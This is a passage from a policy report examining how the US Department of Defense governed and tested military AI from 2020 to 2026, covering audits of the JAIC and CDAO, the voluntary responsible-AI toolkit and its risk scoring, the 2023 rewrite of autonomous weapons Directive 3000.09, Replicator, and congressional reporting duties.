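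The JAIC missed the March 2020 deadline for its governance framework. Its officials said they had lacked the authority to coordinate AI work before the October 2019 designation, and had concentrated on hiring, their own AI projects and the ethical principles. The first 27 staff were on loan for up to six months each, and their constant turnover made the work harder.

The department had also not produced its definition of AI, which was due in August 2019. When the auditors asked five parts of the department for their definitions, each gave a different one. At the Air Force Research Laboratory, a technical manager counted a missile project as AI, but the project's manager said it was not, because the missiles flew in predefined formations. The department's list of AI projects also included some that had ended. Without a common definition and a reliable list, nobody could tell which programs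 the ethical principles applied to or check those programs' test plans.

The auditors found that two of the four services did not enforce strong passwords on the systems they examined, and three had gaps in physical security. A Marine Corps analyst told them that his systems faced no threat because they were not connected to the internet and he trusted the people on the project. The auditors worried mainly about theft, but weak access controls are also a problem for testing, because anyone who can alter the data can change a test's results.

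The auditors made seven recommendations to the JAIC, none of them about test methods. They asked for a definition of AI, a guide to classifying AI information, an inventory of projects, a process for tracking them, a shared repository for data and tools, legal and privacy standards, and a strategy for collaboration. Deasy, replying for the center, agreed or partly agreed with all seven. The auditors accepted his plans for five but rejected his answers on the definition and the classification guide. He had argued that a single definition would not help, citing a study that the JAIC had commissioned from the research organization RAND.

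Deasy also described a new committee structure with nine subcommittees, including one for test and evaluation and one for responsible AI, the department's name for its work to apply the principles. This is the clearest sign in the audit of a plan to connect ethics with testing, but the list doesn't show what the subcommittees did.

The DoD Inspector General's undated list of open recommendations from the audit has three entries, all about security at the military services. They cover passwords, network monitoring, and locks on data centers and servers. The seven governance recommendations are no longer on the list, which suggests that the Inspector General considers them closed. In June 2024, however, the Inspector General found that the department's main AI policy was still in draft and asked again for definitions of basic AI terms.

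### The commission and GAO

Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body to review advances in the field, in the same act as section 238. In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission urged the department to test AI continuously during development and use, share test tools across the services, and build or update test ranges for AI systems. The main technical difficulty is that a model can change after passing a test, and these recommendations addressed it more directly than the principles or the 2020 audit did.

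The commission could only advise, and the department did not issue its first test manual for AI systems until December 2024. The rules on drift in Instruction 5000.98, also issued in 2024, are close to what the commission wanted, though this does not prove that the department adopted them because of the commission.

GAO published *Artificial Intelligence* in February 2022, after interviewing officials from more than 20 defense organizations. It found that most AI for warfighting was still in development. The department lacked skilled staff and usable training data. To train a model to recognize enemy submarines, for instance, it would have to collect and label many images of different submarines. The department also had trouble fitting AI into weapons not designed for it and persuading its personnel to trust the results. It had started training courses and a shared digital platform, but GAO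 judged it too soon to tell whether they worked. GAO's summary of the review contains no recommendations.

### Whether the principles changed any tests

None of these examinations identifies a program that changed its test plan because of the ethical principles. The closest look at a working program is the Inspector General's evaluation of Maven, which ran from October 2020 to October 2021, after Esper had adopted the principles. Its unredacted findings describe contractual performance standards and metrics that Maven's team had devised, but do not mention the five principles. The evaluators were checking compliance with contracting rules, so they may have had no reason to mention them, and Maven's test plans are not public.

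The principles are also unlikely to have had an early effect, because program managers who wanted to follow them had only five short paragraphs of guidance until June 2022, when the department published its strategy for putting them into practice. A voluntary toolkit for applying the principles to individual projects came out of that strategy.

Neglect is only one possible explanation. If most warfighting AI was still in development, many programs would not yet have had an operational test plan to change. Testers also had to judge effectiveness long before 2020, so a conscientious tester could have satisfied much of the "reliable" principle without doing anything new. A change in testing would have been easier to see for "traceable" or "governable", for example if a program had added a test of its shutdown controls and cited the principle as the reason. No such case had become public by the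 end of 2021, and it is more likely than not that the principles had not yet changed any test plan.

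## 2022 to 2024: a new AI office, a voluntary toolkit and overdue policy

In February 2022 the Department of Defense merged the JAIC, its first AI office, with three other organizations. The new office had to spread AI through the department and also write the rules for it. In November 2023 it released a voluntary toolkit to help project teams apply the five ethical principles. By then, the directive that would define the office's authority was 17 months overdue.

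### One office for adoption and rules

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the merger on December 8, 2021, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, or the AI office) began work on February 1, 2022. It absorbed the JAIC, the Chief Data Officer's organization, the Defense Digital Service and the Office of Advancing Analytics. Its chief reported directly to Hicks.

In an evaluation published in November 2024, the DoD Inspector General listed four functions for the chief: leading strategy and policy on data, analytics and AI, breaking down barriers to adoption, providing shared digital infrastructure, and expanding the use of proven tools. Only the first involves writing rules, and none involves approving or stopping a system. The office also inherited the JAIC's duties under section 238, including continuously evaluating AI capabilities.

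Combining these jobs makes some sense, because people who build AI have a better idea of which rules engineers can follow. But the office also had a reason to avoid rules that would slow adoption. According to GAO, officials at two of the merged organizations, the JAIC and the Defense Digital Service, had cautioned against rushing out a "minimum viable product" (the most basic version of a program that is still useful) when the AI would support combat.

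### The 2022 strategy

In June 2022 Hicks issued the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, the department's plan for putting the five principles into practice. It aimed to show that the military's commitment to lawful and ethical behavior applied when it designed, tested, bought and used AI. Hicks also used the strategy to assign roles and to order the department to build tools, according to *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024), a presentation by the AI office's acting chief of responsible AI and a Navy commander.

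The strategy contains 64 tasks, or "lines of effort". According to CDAO's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?*, a guide to the toolkit, the office's responsible AI division coordinated the tasks, while teams in the services and other parts of the department owned them. The division gave technical advice, brought parts of the department together to recommend good practice, and oversaw progress on the strategy. None of the roles listed in the guide gave it power over a program.

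The toolkit was the main product of the strategy. CDAO announced it on November 14, 2023 (*Responsible AI Toolkit*, 2023), about 17 months after Hicks issued the plan. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* describes the first release as a minimum viable product. The office planned to turn the toolkit's risk guide into a full framework with the National Institute of Standards and Technology during fiscal 2024, and to add standard contract language. In February 2024 it was still working on a dashboard for monitoring programs and on a version of the toolkit for reviews under Directive 3000.09.

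### A truck finder goes through the toolkit

A program manager might turn to the toolkit when a unit wants to use an image classifier in a forest that was built to find military trucks in drone footage of a desert. The toolkit is a web application that lists more than 70 tools, most of them open-source software, and has a long set of questions arranged in seven stages: intake, ideation, assessment, development or acquisition, testing, integration and deployment, and use.

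The AI office calls the process of answering the questions a SHIELD assessment, after the initials of its six activities. The team identifies the rules and risks that apply, decides how to measure them, reduces the risks, evaluates the results, checks the records, and monitors the system after fielding.

Each question comes with a chart showing who does the work, who gives final approval, who helps, whom to consult and whom to inform. A manager can therefore leave questions about testing to a test specialist. But CDAO also meant the toolkit for small teams, including "teams of one", so the same person may answer a question and approve the answer.

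At intake, the manager describes the task and how the model relates to existing systems. The forest should come up during ideation, when CDAO's *RAI Toolkit* calls for requirements that include "a complete set of situations and conditions expected". The team also considers how to measure error rates, whether those rates hold in unusual cases, and what could happen if troops use the system for something it was not built to do. A careful manager would add forests to the requirements and collect forest pictures, but someone in a hurry could write only "daylight drone footage".

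The team then records its worries as Statements of Concern. CDAO's *Appendix 4. Statements of Concern Worksheet* suggests as little as a sentence or two for each. One might read, "The model learned from desert footage and may miss trucks under trees." The team estimates each concern's impact and likelihood, gives it a priority, proposes a fix and updates the entry at later stages.

At the acquisition stage, CDAO wants the manager to settle three contract questions: whether auditors will have access to the model, who is responsible if it fails in use, and whether the budget covers monitoring, retraining and routine audits. The team also prepares data cards and model cards, fact sheets about the training data and the model, and considers keeping a table that links each version of the model to its test results. The table would help with the retraining problem because anyone with it could check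 whether the version in the field was the one that passed.

For the testing stage, CDAO lists natural changes in the input (such as a move from desert to forest), deliberate attacks, drift, poisoned training data and human error as things to test against. In the toolkit, it also refers object-detection projects to software that flags inputs unlike the training data, as a way to apply part of the "governable" principle. If it worked, the software could warn an analyst that the forest was unlike the training data, even when the model's confidence scores looked normal.

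Before deployment, CDAO has the team confirm that the model has been tested in an operational setting on the hardware troops will use. The team also checks that users understand the model's limits and have a way to report failures, and that the project has its security approvals. Once the model is in use, trained users monitor its output and the team watches for declining performance.

### How the team scores a risk

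The toolkit's scoring method comes from CDAO's *Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)*. Assessors sort risks into six categories: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability. For each risk, they choose one of four probability bands, from very unlikely (up to about 20%) to very likely (above about 80%), and one of four consequence levels, from minor to extreme. A matrix converts the two ratings into a score. The assessors then decide whether to accept, transfer, reduce or avoid the risk, and score any risk that remains.

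In the guide's worked example, a likely risk with extreme consequences scores 12. After the team responds to it, the risk is very unlikely and scores 4, though its consequences are still extreme. The truck finder's manager could get the same reduction by telling users not to rely on the model in forests and judging that they would obey. The assessment is qualitative, so the manager would not have to base the lower probability on a test.

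Assessors add up the scores in each category. If one AI system depends on another, they also add a share of the other system's total. If the dependency is 30% and the other system's social total is 7, they add 2.1 to the dependent system's social total. Totals with decimals look more precise than they are, because assessors choose each score from four rough bands. A team that lists fewer risks also gets a lower total, so a careless assessment can look better than a thorough one.

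The decision maker chooses the acceptable level of risk. One of the guide's examples requires, among other conditions, that every risk score be below 6 and every category total below 30. The forest risk, now at 4, would meet the first condition. If a system exceeds its limits, the team should "escalate" the decision to field it, but the guide does not specify to whom. The AI office also says it did not intend the guide's questions as "go/no-go criteria".

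### What would stop the truck finder

CDAO labeled the toolkit's most important questions "gates" and told teams to address them all before moving to the next stage. But Johnson and Hanna define gates as "recommended considerations", and each project may have to set its own thresholds for them. CDAO calls the toolkit voluntary and says it has no "legal or policy authority" of its own. A bad answer therefore stops a project only if the manager decides to stop it, or if someone with power over the project under a different rule does.

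| Bad answer about the truck finder | Would it stop the project? |
| --- | --- |
| The requirements leave out forests | No. The toolkit gives no outsider the job of checking them |
| The contractor refuses to let auditors examine the model | No, unless the manager makes access a condition of the contract |
| The model misses half the trucks in forest pictures | No, unless the project has set a pass mark and someone enforces it |
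| Nobody has tested the model under operational conditions | Only if the department's testing rules require that test for this program |
| The project has no authority to operate | Yes. An authorizing official has to approve the system first |

An authority to operate is a formal approval to run a system. It mainly concerns cybersecurity, so an official could grant it to a secure model that is bad at detecting trucks.

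The toolkit has a firmer connection to Directive 3000.09. Since January 2023, projects that need senior review under the directive have had to show that they have plans to follow the ethical principles and the 2022 strategy, and they can use the toolkit to do so. The truck finder would not need that review if it only marked trucks for an analyst.

### Who reads the answers

The manager can export the finished assessment as a PDF or a data file. In its instructions for the web application, CDAO warned users that the application stored none of their answers, so their local copies would be the only ones. CDAO could not read an assessment or learn that a team had skipped a gate unless the team sent the file. The planned dashboard would have let officials follow risks across many programs. In a later version, the *Reliable Artificial Intelligence (RAI) Toolkit*, CDAO encourages teams to create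 accounts and save their projects, but it still describes the toolkit as a self-assessment tool.

The AI office also promoted the records as protection for project owners. If a project came under scrutiny, its team could quickly demonstrate "due diligence" and concentrate on the mission. The records could also save an outside reviewer a lot of time, but the reviewer would still need the test data to check them, because the team writes them and chooses what goes in.

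The department could have made the questions compulsory, as one of its own offices had already done. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military, published similar worksheets in November 2021. According to DIU's *RAI Guidelines 2022 in Review*, vendors, military partners and the unit's program managers "must" address the questions during planning, development and deployment. The AI office based its toolkit partly on these worksheets but did not require answers. Requiring them would have produced a record for every project, though it would not by itself have stopped a bad one.

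The AI office later produced an edition of the toolkit for generative AI, with 33 additional tools and a guide to help users decide whether the technology suits their task. CDAO quoted its chief at the time, Radha Plumb, as saying that a toolkit would help the department deploy new capabilities rapidly. The view that shows only the most essential questions was called the "GATE" filter in the 2024 slides and the "Rapid Deployment Toolkit" in slides from September 2025 (Johnson, 2025). CDAO now calls the whole product the *AI Assurance (AIA) Toolkit* and describes it as a "self-evaluation resource". Neither the original guide nor the 2024 presentation names a project that a team stopped or changed because of an answer to one of the toolkit's questions.

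### No department-wide guidance for buyers

Because the toolkit was voluntary, any obligation to ask for test data or access to a model had to come from elsewhere, such as the rules for buying AI. In June 2023 GAO reported that the department had no overall guidance on AI acquisition and no timeline for producing it. An official in the department's acquisition office told GAO that work on the guidance had paused when the AI office was set up, until the office's chief had a clear plan.

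The services had no formal AI guidance of their own either. An Army official told GAO that commands could approach procurement "as they see fit", which made it harder to fit AI into existing acquisition pathways. The Air Force had written an informal guidebook with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the Space Force relied on Air Force materials. The Marine Corps learned from the other services' experience. A Navy official found the AI office helpful in promoting AI but said the Navy did not depend on its support. Two services could therefore have bought the same truck finder on terms that gave only one of them the right to examine the model.

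GAO also interviewed 13 companies about how they buy AI, including how they test a product before committing to it. The sample was too small and selective to represent industry, but GAO thought the department could draw on the companies' answers. GAO recommended that the AI office make department-wide guidance a priority, and that the Army, Navy and Air Force then each write their own. The department agreed with all four recommendations.

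GAO lists all four recommendations as open, but its progress notes appear to stop in early 2024. At that point the department was promising to issue an instruction by September 2024, and the Air Force expected to finish its guidance by January 2026. The three services were waiting for the AI office to act first, so one missing document could delay all four.

### The overdue charter

The AI office also lacked a charter, the directive that sets out an office's mission, authority and relations with other offices. On February 1, 2022, the day the office opened, Hicks gave it and the department's administration office until June 1 to issue one. The DoD Inspector General found that the charter and an accompanying instruction on data, analytics and AI activities were still drafts in June 2024, two years after the charter's deadline. Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed across the department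 and a shortage of staff to publish policy.

The delay caused confusion about who was responsible for what. Hicks had told the AI office to create "digital infrastructure", but the Chief Information Officer was already responsible for the department's information systems. Officials from the two offices disagreed about what the term covered and worried that their responsibilities overlapped. During the evaluation, the two offices began working together on a database to track AI spending, and the Chief Information Officer handed over two existing instructions on data sharing.

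The evaluators also found more than 60 official documents that still listed the four merged organizations as owners. The draft charter and instruction would have incorporated or canceled only six of those documents. An official in the administration office told the evaluators that the charter "pulls everything together" and would answer questions from Congress and GAO.

A third document was also late. The department's November 2023 strategy for adopting data, analytics and AI required the AI office to write an implementation plan, and that too was still a draft in June 2024. A working group with people from 44 defense organizations had met twice that spring to develop measures of progress. The measures were for tracking adoption of the strategy and would not have shown whether a particular model worked.

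The Inspector General concluded that, because of these delays, the department "may not be effectively implementing or achieving the full benefits of AI". The evidence for this is limited. The evaluators read policy documents and interviewed officials at four headquarters offices, but did not report interviewing any program managers. They documented a dispute between two of those offices but did not link it to any faulty or delayed system. GAO's interviews with the services are better evidence that people buying AI wanted clearer rules.

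The Inspector General had also planned to examine how the AI office bought and developed AI products, but dropped that part of the evaluation after finding the policy gaps and said it would consider a separate evaluation later. Examining those products might have shown whether the office followed its own principles and toolkit. DoD Inspector General Robert Storch called the published report "an important first step" and expected to do more work on AI.

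The report recommended completing and publishing the implementation plan. It also recommended sorting through the old documents and then approving the charter and the instruction.

John Turner, the AI office's acting deputy chief for policy, replied in September 2024 without agreeing or disagreeing with either. He disputed that the missing plan had weakened the office's control over the strategy. He argued that Hicks had already approved the strategy, so the guidance for carrying it out did not need the same formal coordination and signature, and that the working group was already using the guidance. He conceded that the Inspector General had made "a credible claim" about the department's use of AI overall, but wanted the report to blame the department's "organizationally siloed structure". The Inspector General declined because the evaluation had produced no evidence for that explanation.

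Turner's office supplied the finished implementation guidance, and the Inspector General closed the first recommendation. Turner also promised that the new instruction would define basic AI terms, as the Inspector General had been requesting since the 2020 audit. The second recommendation stayed open until the Inspector General could verify that the department had published the charter and the instruction with the definitions.

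### The 2026 follow-up

On June 29, 2026, the Inspector General announced an evaluation of the status of open recommendations from five earlier reports. DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) includes the November 2024 report among them. That report's only open recommendation was on the charter and the instruction, so four years after the charter was due, the Inspector General had not confirmed that the department had met that recommendation.

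It is unclear from the notice whether the department had issued only one of the two documents or had issued both without the promised definitions. Their status after June 2026 is also unclear. The Inspector General addressed the notice to several officials, including the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose organization had absorbed the AI office in 2025. Any new charter would have to reflect that move. Two of the other reports in the follow-up are classified. One is a February 2026 evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, had integrated Project Maven.

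## 2023 to 2025: the rewritten autonomous weapons directive in use

Unlike the toolkit, Directive 3000.09 is binding. On January 25, 2023, Deputy Secretary Hicks signed a rewritten version that kept the senior review for some autonomous weapons and gave the services a practical way to request it. That August, an official told a reporter that the process had started but was classified. The department has not published how many weapons it has approved, refused or excused from review. Congress has since required reports on all three, but none of the reports is public.

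### What the rewrite changed

Horowitz told reporters that the timing of the update came from "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy". Breaking Defense reported that the department has to reissue, update or cancel each directive every ten years. An official called the new text "a clarification, not a major change" in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, a department article reprinted by ASDNews.

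The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps most of the substance of the 2012 version and still does not ban any weapon. It retains the same classes of weapon, the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the two approvals, one before formal development and one before fielding.

The rewritten directive also changed who must approve a weapon. The Under Secretary for Policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff now approve both development and fielding. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the development decision, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the fielding decision. The acquisition under secretary, who is the department's chief weapons buyer, therefore no longer has a say in whether development begins. The research under secretary, who oversees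 developmental testing, has no say in the fielding decision, which is made after the test results are in.

Services also know to send their requests to the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which Horowitz ran, and a flowchart shows which weapons need a review. At a January 2024 event, transcribed in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), Horowitz said the department had created the office because its policy staff wanted a bigger part in speeding up the adoption of new technology. The office therefore has a reason to want the requests approved.

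Scharre had found that nothing in the acquisition process under the 2012 rule made anyone ask whether a weapon needed review. Another change partly closes this gap. The acquisition under secretary must now ensure that the department's buying rules require programs to document why a weapon is exempt. Programs should do this before development and again before fielding. The directive does not require them to send the document to the three signers, so a wrong classification could still go unnoticed.

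The new Autonomous Weapon System Working Group prepares the cases. Its members come from the offices of the three under secretaries, the General Counsel, the AI office, the operational test office and the Joint Staff. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), Horowitz said the group's job was to "put the paper package together" for the senior officials and suggested that it would not make decisions itself. A service can ask the group whether a weapon needs review, but it doesn't have to. The operational test office, the group's most independent member, has no vote.

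The rewritten directive expanded the exemptions. The one for supervised weapons that defend staffed bases now also covers networked defenses in which the weapon is not at the base it protects. A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, as long as they select only equipment as targets. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that this exemption relied heavily on the word "defending". A robot dog carrying supplies through enemy territory could have an autonomous cannon for self-defense, and if it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fire on them, although tanks usually have people inside.

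The rewritten directive requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with the department's five ethical principles and its 2022 responsible AI strategy. It also states explicitly that the testing duties apply on every acquisition pathway, whether or not a program is on the oversight list. Testers have to look for unexpected behavior and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram an AI weapon with new data. But a cheap weapon that is not on the list may have to pass only tests that nobody outside its military service has approved.

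### A loitering munition goes through the rule

A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Suppose the Army wants one with a camera and an image classifier trained to recognize one model of enemy tank. In its first mode, the munition sends video to a soldier, who picks the tank to attack. The second mode is for when the enemy jams radio links. The soldier marks a search area on a map, sets a time limit and launches the munition, which attacks the first tank its classifier recognizes and can't be called back. Horowitz describes a weapon much like this in Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a 2026 interview.

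The munition would be semi-autonomous and exempt if it had only the first mode, but the second makes it autonomous. Selecting a "specific target group" would keep the weapon semi-autonomous, and the Army might argue that the soldier had done so. A particular formation of tanks would qualify as such a group, but the directive's glossary excludes "a general class of targets" and gives a particular model of tank as an example. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches drones at a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for the individual tanks.

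None of the other exemptions applies, because the munition is lethal and is used to attack rather than defend. The Army must submit it for review because it has both modes.

Because intended use still decides a weapon's class, the Army could avoid this by declaring that it intends troops to use only the first mode, even if the software for the second stays on board. Just Security gives the real example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. In 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still had to approve each attack. The directive forbids commanders from using an exempt weapon beyond its exemption without approval, but it creates no outside inspection to catch those who do.

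The Army can build and test prototypes without a senior review. If it gives them to a unit for operational use, though, that counts as fielding, even if the program still calls them prototypes. Before formal development, and again before fielding, the three officials then on the panel must verify seven points. The Army might bring them this evidence:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
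| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgment | A design that lets soldiers choose the area, time limit and type of target | Exercises in which soldiers used these settings well |
| Limits | A design that makes the munition abort when it reaches the edge of its area or runs out of time | No separate item |
| Bystanders | An explanation of how the design and tactics reduce the risk to, for example, buses and friendly tanks | No separate item |
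| Failures | Safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity features in the design | The finished features, and a system for noticing changes in terrain, data and use |
| Testing | A test plan that includes decoys and jamming | Results from those tests, and a demonstration of quick reprogramming |
| Ethical principles | Plans to follow them | Grounds for expecting the munition's use to follow them |
| Training | No separate item | Courses and manuals that explain what the munition does badly |
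| Controls | No separate item | Controls that trained soldiers understand and can use to switch functions off |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A full legal review |

The items on bystanders and ethical principles are new, as are the geographic limit, the monitoring system and the demonstration of reprogramming. The directive still sets no maximum error rate. The research under secretary is supposed to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but the directive contains none. If the munition mistakes a bus for a tank once in 200 attacks, the three officials have to decide whether that is acceptable.

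Suppose they approve the munition for use in deserts, and six months later the Army retrains its classifier for forests. The Army must first test the new software to check that the update has not weakened any critical safety features. If the update adds a mode, the operational test office can order tests of that mode. If it changes how the munition moves between modes, for example by making it start searching on its own whenever it loses its radio link, the office can order a new operational test of the whole system. Such retesting is in tension with the exemption from follow-on operational testing that Instruction 5000.98 gives programs on the urgent and middle-tier pathways.

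The update also needs a new senior review, at both gates, if the software, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. A move from desert to forest probably meets that test, while retraining on more desert pictures probably doesn't. The directive does not define "substantially" or name the person who decides, so the first judgment again falls to the service. A first approval worded to cover "open country" would allow more updates without a new review than one for a particular desert. At the CSIS event Horowitz called the review "a huge bureaucratic lift", and a service that wants to keep retraining its munition has a strong incentive to ask for broad wording and to call each update minor.

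Finally, the Army could seek a waiver. Any one of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman may ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", which the directive does not define or limit in time. The 2012 directive did not allow the legal review to be waived. The new waiver clause has no such exception, but the services must still review the legality of every weapon under a separate duty. The waiver clause also does not cover testing, so a munition with a waiver would still have to go through realistic tests.

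### What officials have disclosed about reviews

On the day of the rewrite, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* called the department a "transparent global leader" in setting policy on military AI. Officials have since disclosed less about reviews than they did in 2019, when a spokesperson said that no weapon had needed one.

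DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports what the department said about these reviews in 2023. Horowitz described the working group as "a clearing house" for people who were unsure whether their systems needed review, and said there were always "lots of conversations" about different systems. At a conference in August, a senior official who worked on autonomy said, "We have started that process", and added that the subject was "not unclassified". In September a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, and had nothing to add when DefenseScoop asked whether silence was official policy.

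The August remark is the best public evidence that reviews have taken place, but the official was unnamed and did not mention a weapon or a decision. "Started" could mean that the three signers were considering a case, or only that the working group had begun to meet. The official did say that people were putting the "rigor" of the new version into practice, which suggests at least some work on real systems.

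Later reports add almost nothing. In December 2024, DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) described officials as still "tight-lipped" about which weapons had gone through review and the results. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. In July 2026, Just Security knew of no report that the military had deployed a fully autonomous weapon for attack, or of any department statement denying it.

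### Replicator and the caseload

In August 2023 Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field several thousand cheap, expendable autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months, mainly to counter China's larger forces. The Defense Innovation Unit led it. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that observers expected the plan to force "hard decisions" about which AI was trustworthy enough to put on weapons. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell Bajak whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

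The officials approve each type of weapon, not each copy, so thousands of drones would not require thousands of reviews. Many types would have needed no review, because the directive does not apply to unarmed drones and exempts armed drones that fly themselves while a person chooses the target. Hicks similarly said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons.

Replicator could still have changed how reviews worked. The directive requires both approvals for weapons that the department develops and then fields. A drone that a company had already finished would therefore seem to need only the second, and officials would first see it when the department was ready to give it to troops. By then they would have lost the chance to change the design cheaply, and they would have had to decide under a public two-year deadline.

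Horowitz's policy office also both worked on Replicator and received the requests for senior review. At the CSIS event, he said its role in Replicator was to help identify key capabilities and check that the chosen systems fitted the national defense strategy. An outside reviewer would not have had this conflict of interest, though the conflict doesn't mean the office treated any drone leniently.

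The department has not published how many Replicator systems went through review, so outsiders cannot tell how many cases the plan added, if any.

### What Congress has asked to see

Congress has responded to the silence with three reporting duties, each in an annual defense authorization act.

- Since fiscal 2024, the Secretary has had to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons for it.
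- The fiscal 2025 act requires an annual report through 2029, with the first due by December 31, 2025. As set out in the U.S. Congress' *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, it must list the weapons that senior officials have approved, those that have received waivers, those under review and those not approved. The approvals and waivers must have dates.
- The fiscal 2026 act requires notice of each waiver within 30 days, including the reason for it, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* also extends the annual report to legal reviews, including any that the department has waived.

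Together these documents would supply the missing count. The first annual report was supposed to cover all earlier periods the Secretary considered relevant, so it could also have shown whether any weapon went through review or received a waiver before 2023.

The annual reports and waiver notices must be unclassified, but both may have a classified annex. The law does not require the department to publish the unclassified part, and the committees have not released one. The Congressional Research Service described the reporting duties in March 2026, almost three months after the first report was due, but cited no results. It is not publicly known whether the department delivered the report on time or put all the weapons' names in the annex.

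Even a complete report would omit the tank-hunting munition if the Army had classed it as semi-autonomous. The document explaining the exemption would show how the Army decided this, but Congress has not asked for such documents.

### Human Rights Watch's criticism and the department's defense

Human Rights Watch, again writing with the Harvard Law School clinic, reviewed the 2023 text. It welcomed the new limits on where a weapon may attack but called the directive as a whole "an inadequate response". It objected that officials could still waive the review, that nobody had defined an "appropriate" level of judgment, and that the policy continued to allow weapons that target people if the signers approved them. It also pointed out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones. The group wanted transparent reviews and limits on waivers.

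Some of its other criticisms, about wording, are weaker. One is that the department narrowed the definition of an "unintended engagement" from force that damages unintended people or objects to force used against them. On that reading, a weapon that hit its intended target but also wrecked a nearby water system might not count as having failed. An official replied that the change was meant to broaden the term. The full definition still includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", which addresses much of the concern, though the department decides what is unacceptable.

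Human Rights Watch also noted that "sufficient confidence" had replaced "ensure" in the passage on what tests must achieve, and that the department had deleted a reference to losing "control" of a weapon to unauthorized parties. The official said the deletion was for "technical accuracy". But "ensure" still appears in the section on testing, and the new text still requires developers to guard against outsiders who interfere with a weapon. These edits would probably not change how the Army tested its munition, though the waiver and the undefined standard of judgment could affect whether anyone stopped it.

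After leaving government, Horowitz presented the department's defense that the review comes on top of the testing and legal checks every weapon must pass. He said the reviewers use "a simple checklist" based on existing rules, which any sound weapon should be able to meet. He had also argued at the CSIS event that the military has more reason than anyone to want safe weapons, because commanders cannot use a weapon they don't trust.

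The argument from self-interest is partly right, because troops who work beside a weapon want it to be reliable. But the Army had the same incentive with Patriot, which still shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The incentive is weaker when the people at risk are foreign civilians and the program is behind schedule. If the checklist mostly repeats existing rules, the review mainly adds the attention of three very senior people, which is valuable if they are willing to refuse a weapon. Horowitz, a former insider, said in the 2026 interview with Schneider that it was "tough" to imagine an autonomous weapon that ran on a large language model passing the review. However, no refusal has become public.

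### Secret reviews and Congress

Oversight is possible in secret, because a reviewer can stop a weapon without the public hearing about it. The three signers can do this and can demand the evidence. They work outside the program, but they all belong to the department that wants the weapon.

Congress is independent of the department and can stop a weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) lists options for lawmakers that include writing the directive's requirements into law and restricting money for autonomous weapons. However, Congress lacks evidence, because the annual report it receives gives names, dates and outcomes but no test results. A committee member could learn that the officials had approved the tank-hunting munition without learning how often it had attacked a bus in tests. The committees can ask for the test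 data in a classified briefing, but how well they oversee the weapons then depends on whether they know what to ask for.

The list of weapons not approved could matter most. If it contained even one weapon the services wanted, committee members would know the officials had used their power to refuse. An empty list would be harder to interpret, because a service might have withdrawn a weak proposal before the officials voted. Members who learned of a bad approval from a classified annex would have trouble building support for cutting off funding, since they could not describe the problem in public.

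A secret review could count as oversight if the committees received the test evidence and were prepared to act on it. Nothing public shows that either has happened, so the senior review still appears to be a procedure rather than oversight, though the committees may have information that is not public.

Some lawmakers have wanted information that the annual report's lists would not include. In June 2026, after the White House ordered another rewrite of the directive, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Secretary to ask how the new version would prevent attacks on friendly troops and whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on their territory. Gallego (2026) also asked whether the department's autonomous warfare group had any staff assigned to preventing civilian harm.

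The same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the senior review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets, and create a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Congress was still considering safeguards in late October (Price, *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*, 2026). If the repository became law and the committees had access to it, they could compare what the signers approved with how the weapons behaved.

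## December 2024 to 2025: the first test manual for AI systems

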